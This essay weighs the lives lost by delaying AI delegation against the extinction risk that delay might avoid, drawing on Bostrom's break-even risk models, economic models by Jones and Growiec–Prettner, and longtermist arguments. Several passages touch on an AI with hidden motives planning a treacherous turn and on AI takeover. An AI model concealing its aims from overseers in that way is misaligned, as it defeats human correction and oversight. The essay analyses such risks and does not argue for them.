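RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of how delaying driverless cars would affect road deaths, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published in full as *The Enemy of Good*. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and adoption then takes only 30 years. The early start saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, and the late start saves 580,000. Starting early saves more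 lives in the long run in all 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

The forecast's dates were wrong, since driverless cars did not go on general sale in 2020. Waymo's total mileage to June 2026 is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But the cars that reached the road were much more than 10% safer, which strengthens the case against waiting for perfection. Kalra still favoured something between the two scenarios, because one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles.

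The argument for starting early applies poorly to an AI with hidden motives. Driverless cars improve with use because their mistakes are visible and each one harms only a few people. An AI planning a treacherous turn would give its overseers no such mistakes to correct. Even with cars, correction can be slow. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road-safety regulator is examining whether Waymo has stopped its cars from driving past stopped school buses. Waymo said it finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened later. Waymo reported no collisions.

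### Could AI cure most diseases within ten years?

Road safety alone could not produce losses in the millions, since all US road deaths in 2016 come to about 1% of the 3.1 million lives in the earlier estimate. Most of the loss would have to come from medicine, where expectations are very high. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biologist, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, which is the kind of loss that a delay causes.

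AI might well discover that many cures in ten years. It is much less likely that most patients would have received them by then, because several slow steps come after discovery.

Greater intelligence cannot easily shorten clinical trials. The Swedish screening trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The researchers had to wait two years after screening to see which women developed cancer. Trials of drugs to prevent dementia or heart disease may take longer because these illnesses develop over many years. AI could still help by proposing drugs that fail less often, or by finding early signs in the blood that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit, though regulators would first need evidence that they do.

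After a treatment is discovered, factories have to make it, and some of the newest cancer therapies require technicians to modify each patient's cells. Health systems also have to pay for the treatment and deliver it. Tuberculosis has been curable since the mid-twentieth century and still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries. If an AI discovered a better tuberculosis drug, that would not by itself get the drug to a village without a clinic.

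Obstacles outside the laboratory, such as limited trial capacity, reduce the loss from withholding delegation only if they would delay treatment anyway. Suppose hospitals can run trials of 100 new drugs a year and supervised AI already proposes 300 good candidates. Letting an AI run the laboratories unchecked and propose 1,000 would not get more drugs into trials, although the best 100 might be better. But if laboratory work is the slow step and trials have room to spare, a year's delay in the laboratory means patients get new drugs a year later.

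People can also use many of an AI's medical discoveries without taking its word for them, because a trial tests a drug on patients in the same way whether a chemist or an AI designed it. Delegating approval to an AI would shorten only the regulator's review. Suppose a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, and the review accounts for one of them. If reviewers assisted by AI could finish in six months, an AI that decided instantly would get the drug to patients only six months sooner.

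The strongest reason to expect a larger loss is speed. Even if thousands of AIs could plan and interpret experiments many times faster than people, a laboratory would work only as fast as its scientists if they had to approve each step. As AI improved, supervised AI would fall further behind unsupervised AI, and a larger share of the benefit would depend on delegation. A laboratory could avoid some of this delay by checking results in batches or approving whole programmes of experiments, but its scientists would then examine less of the work and come closer to delegating it.

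Suppose Amodei's forecast is right and AI could prevent half of all deaths, and that half of this benefit depends on delegation. Delaying delegation by a year would then mean 15.5 million preventable deaths. The delay would be justified if it cut extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points. Amodei himself argues for slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

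Amodei proposes slowing the improvement of AI itself, which would sacrifice more than withholding delegation because it would also delay what supervised AI could do. If AI could prevent 20% of deaths, as assumed earlier, losing a year of all its benefits would mean 12.4 million more deaths, four times as many as losing a year of delegation. Justifying that loss would require cutting extinction risk by about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for a year without delegation.

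### Catastrophes that AI might prevent

People who withhold delegation also give up some protection against other disasters. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He also expects the risk from technologies other than AI to grow. Amodei adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-built AI will probably be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

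Expected deaths from disasters that would kill many people, but not everyone, can be added to ordinary deaths. If there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, the expected toll is a million deaths a year. If delegation would halve that chance, withholding it for a year adds 500,000 expected deaths and raises the threshold by about 0.006 percentage points.

Protection against extinction can matter more. Suppose causes other than the AI in question carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. If AI could remove 40% of that risk, and half of that reduction depended on delegation, delaying delegation by a year would add 0.02 percentage points to extinction risk. To be justified, the delay would then have to reduce misalignment risk by 0.06 points instead of 0.04. These numbers are also only illustrative, and estimates of the yearly risk differ widely.

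On the impersonal view, a much smaller cut in extinction risk is enough to justify the loss of 3.1 million lives, but the added risk of extinction by a biological weapon counts for as much as before against the cut in AI risk. Either kind of extinction would prevent the same future lives, so an extra 0.02 points of risk from biological weapons still cancels out a 0.02-point cut in the risk from misaligned AI.

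Some of these defences need delegation much more than others. A government can ask an AI how a rival is likely to respond to a threat and then decide for itself what to do. Public health officials can check an AI's design for a vaccine before anyone receives it. But a cyberattack may spread through a power grid in seconds, too fast for a person to approve each countermeasure, so an AI may have to act alone to stop it. To do that, the AI needs control of the grid, which would make it much more dangerous if it were misaligned.

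## How much risk people alive today would gain by accepting

The death counts above assume today's lifespans. If an aligned AI could also halt ageing, everyone alive would have far more to gain, and a person who cared only about living longer should be willing to accept a very large risk. Bostrom calculates how large that risk could be on the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

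### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30), rounded down.

With an aligned superintelligence, people alive today would live about another 1,400 years on average, assuming that medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If that rate never rose with age, average remaining life would be 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom considers the figure cautious because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

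The last premise is that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. The break-even rule gives the same answer, since B is 1,360 extra years, L is the 40 years people would lose, and 1,360/1,400 is 97%.

A more general formula allows for changes in the quality of life:

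break-even risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m₀ 1/40 and m₁ 1/1,400. If quality stays the same, q₀ and q₁ cancel and the break-even risk is again 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, m₁ would be 1/60 and the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

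For a decision about delegation, 40 years is probably too low a starting point, because supervised AI could lengthen lives too. If it gave people 80 years, the break-even risk would fall only to 94%. If it found many of the treatments for ageing and gave people 700 years, the break-even risk would be 50%.

The 97% refers to the chance of extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it had a 50% chance of doing so and otherwise left people with their present 40 remaining years, the limit on misalignment would be about 98.6%.

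A high break-even risk does not justify leaving avoidable risk in place. In this model, each percentage point of risk removed before launch adds 14 years to every person's life expectancy (1% of 1,400). In a separate model of when to launch, Bostrom weighs such gains against the deaths that occur during a delay.

### Better years, distant years and extra years

If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 97% to 98.6%. The increase is small because 97% is already close to the maximum of 100%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same doubling in quality would raise the break-even risk from 33% to 67%.

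Many people also care less about their distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A 1,400-year life expectancy is then worth 33 of today's years and a 40-year one is worth 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

Extra years may also be worth less to people who already expect many. Bostrom models this by valuing a life of x years in proportion to x^(1−γ), where a higher γ means the value of each additional year falls faster. Estimates from health economics suggest a γ of about 0.26, which gives a break-even risk of 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or 93%.

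That is a mild adjustment, since someone with this γ would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a 50% chance of death for the same gain, and many would probably refuse at 40% too. For those who would refuse at 40%, the break-even risk would be lower than his estimate.

| Years left after a successful launch | Other assumptions | Break-even risk |
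|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | None | 97% |
| 1,400 | Life twice as good | 98.6% |
| 1,400 | Diminishing value of extra years | 93% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 | All three adjustments | 61% |
| 60 | None | 33% |
| 60 | Life twice as good | 67% |
| 60 | 3% discount rate | 15% |

Some people hold that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would greatly reduce the value of a successful launch. He rejects it because people may be judging old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it. Many old people value their time highly even now. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

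### Old and young, sick and well

The break-even risk depends on how many years a person has left, so a single figure for everyone hides a conflict of interest. At a 3% discount rate, a person with 5 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 87%, but a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 34%. Without discounting, the difference is small (99.6% and 95.7%), because even 60 years is short compared with 1,400 years.

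Present quality of life matters in a similar way. If illness or poverty makes someone's life half as good as the average, and a successful launch would remove that disadvantage, their break-even risk at a 3% discount rate is 72% instead of 44%. People who are old, sick or poor therefore tend to gain more from an early launch. Old and sick people are also less likely to survive until a safer one.

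People's preferences may differ from what would lengthen their own lives. A grandmother might prefer a later, safer launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one to save her. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

Many moral views hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This idea, called prioritarianism, generally raises the acceptable risk. In a population divided equally between people with 5 years left to live and people with 60, the overall break-even risk is 60% at a 3% discount rate. It rises to 69% if the interests of those with 5 years left count double.

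The effect depends on who counts as worse off. Someone with few years left seems unlucky, but so does someone who has lived only a few years, and giving priority to the latter would favour the young. Bostrom tests this idea by imagining a single dose of a treatment and two people, aged 10 and 20, who would each die at 30 without it and live to 50 with it. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because they have lived less. On the full cup view, however, the young have the stronger claim because the old have already had a complete life, so the acceptable risk would be lower.

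Giving priority to the poor supports accepting a higher risk only if they would share in the benefits. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, so they appear to have more to gain. But if treatments for ageing spread as unevenly as the cure for tuberculosis has, poor people would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else for a much smaller chance of a long life.

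### When AI brings wealth but not longer life

Extra income justifies much less risk than extra years do. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to run it. If humanity survives, people keep the level of consumption they have reached. Another year of growth is worth the risk as long as:

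v(c) < g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly extinction risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone who consumes c a year, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, the planner should start the AI, then stop it once people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

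How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter also called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%.

When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, the average American is at 6 today and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth could raise wellbeing by at most a sixth. The planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. When γ is 3, the planner accepts a total risk of only 2%.

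These results are also sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below the value of a year of life today, so the planner never starts the AI at any of these values of γ.

Poorer people would accept more risk for growth because extra consumption matters more to them. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want the AI to run until the total risk reached about 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average would not want it to run at all.

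The planner accepts much more risk if AI lengthens lives. In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single extinction risk at launch, and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. With a γ of 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29%. With a γ of 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

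The added years account for most of the risk worth accepting, because their value isn't capped by how good a single year can be. At the discount rate Jones uses, halving the death rate lengthens a life from the equivalent of 50 years to 67, which would justify a 25% risk even without extra wealth. Infinite wealth without longer lives would justify only a 7% risk when γ is 2.

Jones's planner also counts people born later, so the model is not purely person-affecting. When the planner gives the distant future much more weight, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 3% if AI brings only infinite wealth, but rises to about 91% if it also halves the death rate, since every later generation would live longer too. The 91% figure assumes that death rates would never fall without the AI, which is harder to believe over longer periods.

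Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far lower limit for an AI that takes over society's main decisions. They argue that growth could reach about 30% a year only if people stopped making those decisions, because human judgement would be too slow. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75%. With a 3% discount rate and a γ of 1.5, their planner would accept the takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. The limit is 45% when γ is 1 and about 0.001% when γ is 2. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner with a γ of 1.5 would accept the takeover only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

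Growiec and Prettner's limits differ from Jones's partly because the AI in their main comparison makes people richer without making them live longer, and partly because they treat people today as already very close to the ceiling on wellbeing. Their results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which at a γ of 1.5 makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, based on standard American estimates of the value of a life. The 0.28% limit is therefore much stricter than those estimates support, though in both models wealth alone justifies little extinction risk once wellbeing has a ceiling.

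### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

People who would accept a risk to get AI's benefits may still have good reason to spend heavily on reducing it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and estimates how much spending would be justified, giving no weight to future generations.

The estimate starts from the $10 million value that US agencies typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones does not claim this was the right amount, but the response suggests that large sacrifices to avoid small risks of death are not unusual.

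The right amount also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Because nobody knows the true values, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1%, or about $850 per American, in 65% of cases, and zero in 33%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The case for large budgets therefore depends heavily on how well safety research works, and Jones's ranges for that are assumptions.

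Growiec and Prettner find that even larger sacrifices would be worthwhile. With a γ of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because the planner's income grows by 30% a year, so consumption would return to its original level in about seven years. The planner would also give up at least 10% of consumption to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction combined with a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later.

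### Objections to the life-expectancy argument

Bostrom notes that the risk in the simple model can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. A critic used this to construct a bargain in which an AI is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the bargain horrifying, but it is arguably better than the gamble because it guarantees survivors, who could rebuild and have children.

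Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching at a risk below 97% would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how benefits are distributed and whether extra years of life diminish in value. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery that kills most people also produces very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

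The critic answered that the same comparison works at lower risks. For instance, a 44% chance of extinction corresponds to a bargain that kills 44% of people for certain. The appeal to technological progress is also weak when a developer knows the risk and chooses to launch anyway. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying, and acknowledges that people who think extinction is worse would set stricter limits.

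Another objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the 1,400-year premise. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that anyone who assumes that only AI can offer near-immortality, and that only people now alive matter, is already committed to gambling almost everything. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked extinction for a slim hope of immortality.

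If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of delivering 1,400-year lives and otherwise left people with 40 years, the break-even risk would still be 77%. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, it would be about 3%. By this reasoning, a medieval ruler who thought an alchemist's elixir had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working that well should have accepted a 3% risk of human extinction to try it. Discounting future years and valuing each added year less than the last weaken the argument for such gambles, which is a reason to take the adjusted figures more seriously than the unadjusted 97%.

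Counting only the years people would live leaves out other things they want, such as good lives for their children and the survival of humanity. Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more complex morality, though worth studying separately, and he accepts that the wish for humanity to survive needs its own analysis.

If someone expects humanity to survive without superintelligence, their break-even risk falls as they place more value on that survival. If they value it as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, their break-even risk is about 49% instead of 97%. If they value it ten times as much, the figure is about 9%.

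Commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about how much people value humanity's continuation. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey whose respondents did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Neither kind of evidence is decisive, because people can have few children and still want humanity to continue, and governments may plan for nuclear waste because the law requires it.

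A gain in life expectancy does not give anyone the right to impose the gamble. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and one commenter objected that his analysis leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that studying the risks can inform the decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The commenter expected people to cite the paper in favour of faster development anyway, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

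## The longtermist case against accepting extinction risk

A gamble that could give eight billion people longer lives also puts at stake everyone who might live after them. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) recounts a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

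Longtermists build on this thought. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Applied to AI, the longtermist case against accepting extinction risk has five premises:

1. The future could hold vastly more good than the present.
2. Human extinction would forfeit nearly all of it.
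3. Delaying a beneficial technology would forfeit only a sliver of it.
4. The good in lives that may never exist counts as much as the good in present lives.
5. People should choose the option with the highest expected value.

If all five hold, even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that raising the chance of eventually settling space matters far more than settling it sooner. If ten billion people could live around each star in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling it would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay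 of more than ten million years.

If humanity would last a billion years and every year is equally good, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth ten million years. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion. The earlier estimate for people alive today, based on 3.1 million deaths for each year of delay, required a cut of 0.04 percentage points, which is 400,000 times as large. The longtermist calculation overstates the loss from waiting, because it counts a year of delay as a year in which nobody lives.

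The argument can also be made by counting lives. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is 10^16 future lives of about a century each, assuming that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares this with the 8,000 expected deaths from the same risk if only people now alive count. Bostrom's estimate rises to 10^52 lives or more for a future in which software minds spread through space.

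Much smaller numbers support the same conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill point out that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then be worth 2,000 years of delay, far longer than anyone proposes to wait for safer AI. Premise 3 is therefore hard to dispute, provided the delay eventually ends.

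### Whether possible people count

Someone with a person-affecting view rejects premise 4. According to Bostrom, if such a person also expects nobody now alive to see the settlement of space, then for them the loss from extinction would be about 40 years of each present life, which is on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important to them but would not override everything else.

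Such a person can't easily count people in the far future as beneficiaries either. A decision about AI affects when people meet and have children, so it changes who is born. Almost everyone born centuries from now would not have existed under a different decision, so that decision could not have made their lives better or worse.

Philosophers also disagree about whether adding a happy person to the world makes the world better. According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill offer readers who doubt this a fallback argument that if there will be a large future population anyway, people today may be able to improve its wellbeing. This argument gives a reason to prevent an AI takeover that leaves billions of descendants miserable, but not to prevent extinction, because extinction leaves nobody whose life could go better.

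Bostrom also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who gives a different reason for wanting humanity to survive. Adams thinks people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project that includes science, art, the search for a more just society and the lives of their grandchildren. On this view, extinction is worse than the deaths of eight billion people alone. But the view gives no way to calculate how much delay a reduction in risk would justify, since the project does not obviously become ten times as important if ten times as many people take part. A person who agrees with Adams has a strong reason to refuse a 5% risk of extinction, but no particular reason to wait ten million years to reduce that risk by one percentage point.

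One can also accept that survival has enormous value but deny that this settles what anyone should do. Greaves and MacAskill defend separate claims about value and duty, as Thornley explains in a *Summary* of their paper. The step from value to duty relies on the idea that when the stakes are high enough, ordinary duties and personal freedoms count for little in comparison. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that there are strong grounds for rejecting this idea. A health minister who withholds delegation lets some of today's patients die, partly for the sake of people who may never exist. Someone who thinks the minister has a special duty to those patients can agree with every number above and still object to withholding delegation.

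### How long humanity would last after surviving AI

The figure of ten million years for one percentage point of extinction risk assumes that humanity would last a billion years if it survived AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely have little reason to assume this. Toby Ord, another philosopher, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity would probably not last another thousand years.

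In Thorstad's simplest model, each century of human life has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to four centuries. At 0.1%, it comes to 999. Suppose that delegating to an AI adds a single extra risk of extinction at the start. Each percentage point of that risk forfeits 1% of the expected future:

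| Risk in each later century | Expected future | Value of one percentage point of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 years | 4 years |
| 1% | 9,900 years | 99 years |
| 0.1% | 99,900 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 billion years | about 10 million years |

Bostrom's exchange rate therefore requires later centuries to be about two million times safer than a pessimist thinks this one is. Still, even the four years of human life in the top row would justify a long delay in delegation, because a year without delegation loses only part of a year's value. If delegation would make life 10% better, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk would justify waiting roughly 40 years.

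Assuming that later centuries are more valuable does not rescue the pessimist's case for reducing extinction risk. Thorstad tries a version in which a century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, so the hundredth century from now is worth 10,000 times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and almost 50,000 if it is 0.2%. The benefit is smaller when the risk is higher because humanity is less likely to survive to the more valuable centuries.

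The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a term Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall very low if humanity survives this period. The value of cutting risk now depends on how long the period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century in either case, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends.

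Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a rapid fall in risk and finds none of them strong enough. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has shown how greater wisdom would cut the risk many times over within a few centuries. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks combined at only one in 10,000 for the next century, and a colony on Mars would probably offer little protection from a misaligned superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

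Thorstad mentions a fourth reason in a footnote but sets it aside. AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by letting a single authority manage every other risk. This possibility matters most for a decision about delegation. If an aligned superintelligence would make later centuries far safer, surviving its arrival could be worth almost as much as Bostrom supposes, but humanity could also lose a great deal by never building one.

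### Survival is not enough

Premise 2 assumes that extinction would destroy nearly everything of value and that survival would preserve it, but neither is certain. An AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation, and whether that would have any value depends partly on whether its members were conscious. Bostrom lists a wealthy future run by machines without experiences as a possible existential catastrophe. Humanity could also survive but use its future poorly.

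Bostrom's rule of thumb for acting on behalf of humanity, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, disputes the rule with an example. In its example, terrorists could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% worse. If a future with neither extinction nor that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet maxipok favours the government.

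The paper separates the two effects of an action with a formula:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. For the world government, the first term is 1 and the second is -5.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, because then only the chance of catastrophe would matter. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would converge on the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Different groups could also control different parts of space and use them better or worse, so the total value could fall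 anywhere between the extremes.

This criticism can count for or against withholding delegation. The first powerful AI systems might entrench whatever values and institutions existed when people handed them control, and the paper lists delaying such systems as one way to give people more time to think. But a delay that put all advanced AI under one government's control might, like the strong world government, reduce the danger of extinction while making the future worse, so anyone who proposes a delay has to consider who would enforce it.

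### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If premise 5 is applied without limit, every decision depends on tiny probabilities. Häggström guesses that crossing a street has a greater than 10^-30 chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the expected loss from crossing the street would be at least 10^22 lives.

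Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid such results. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades, each apparently an improvement, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and dies that night.

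There are only three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find each one hard to accept. A reckless person accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept this whenever the value of a payoff has no upper limit. A reckless person would also give up any finite good, however large and certain, for the slightest chance of an infinite one. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes the same attitude towards losses: for every bad outcome, there is some disaster so terrible that even a tiny chance of it is worse.

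A timid person at some point stops accepting more risk for a larger payoff. The most natural reason is that there is a ceiling on how much good is possible, but then the value of helping people here depends on what has happened elsewhere. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe is already near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost nothing.

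Timid people must also reject some very attractive offers. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second version is surely better: it saves 10,000 lives instead, except that one winning ticket in a hundred saves only 999. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger prize by ten and reducing the smaller one by one life, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves no one. Anyone who still prefers the original raffle must explain which change made things worse.

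Ignoring very small probabilities is another form of timidity, and the rule has to be stated carefully. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each very unlikely, so someone who ignored each of them would treat the whole chance as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a more workable rule, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes, best and worst, except to break ties, but it is still timid.

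The last way out is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The dying person could then prefer each ticket to the one before it and also prefer the first to the last, so no ticket would be best.

None of this is a reason to accept a 5% or even a 1% risk of extinction, because those probabilities are not tiny. A person could ignore every chance below one in a million and still refuse both. The longtermist argument is harder to apply to smaller decisions. If letting an AI approve drugs added one in ten billion to the risk of extinction, the expected loss would be a million lives out of Bostrom's 10^16, far more than the 10,000 patients it might save. But healthier people might cope better with a pandemic, which could lower the risk of extinction by just as much, and nobody can measure either effect. Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would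 almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, which could be good or bad, than for its direct benefit. A drug regulator can't get a usable answer from the longtermist calculation, so the number of patients saved is a better guide.

Very low risk estimates also deserve suspicion. Bostrom notes that the chance of a hidden flaw in a safety analysis can easily exceed the estimated risk. If engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000.

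### Refusing carries existential risk too

Someone who accepts all five premises need not refuse to delegate to an AI just because its risk exceeds zero. The choice depends on the total risk with and without delegation, and withholding delegation has risks of its own. Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He notes that since extinction is possible whatever people do, that rule would compare options as if extinction were certain, and so would favor enjoying the time left.

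Suppose that delegating today carries a 5% risk of extinction, and that an aligned AI would eliminate the risk from all other causes. Until people delegate, those other causes carry a risk of 0.1% a year. If ten years of safety work would cut the AI's risk to 2%, waiting and then delegating carries a total risk of about 3%, so waiting is better. If the work achieved nothing, the total would be about 6%, and waiting would have made extinction more likely. As in the earlier comparison with biological weapons, the size of the future doesn't affect which option is better.

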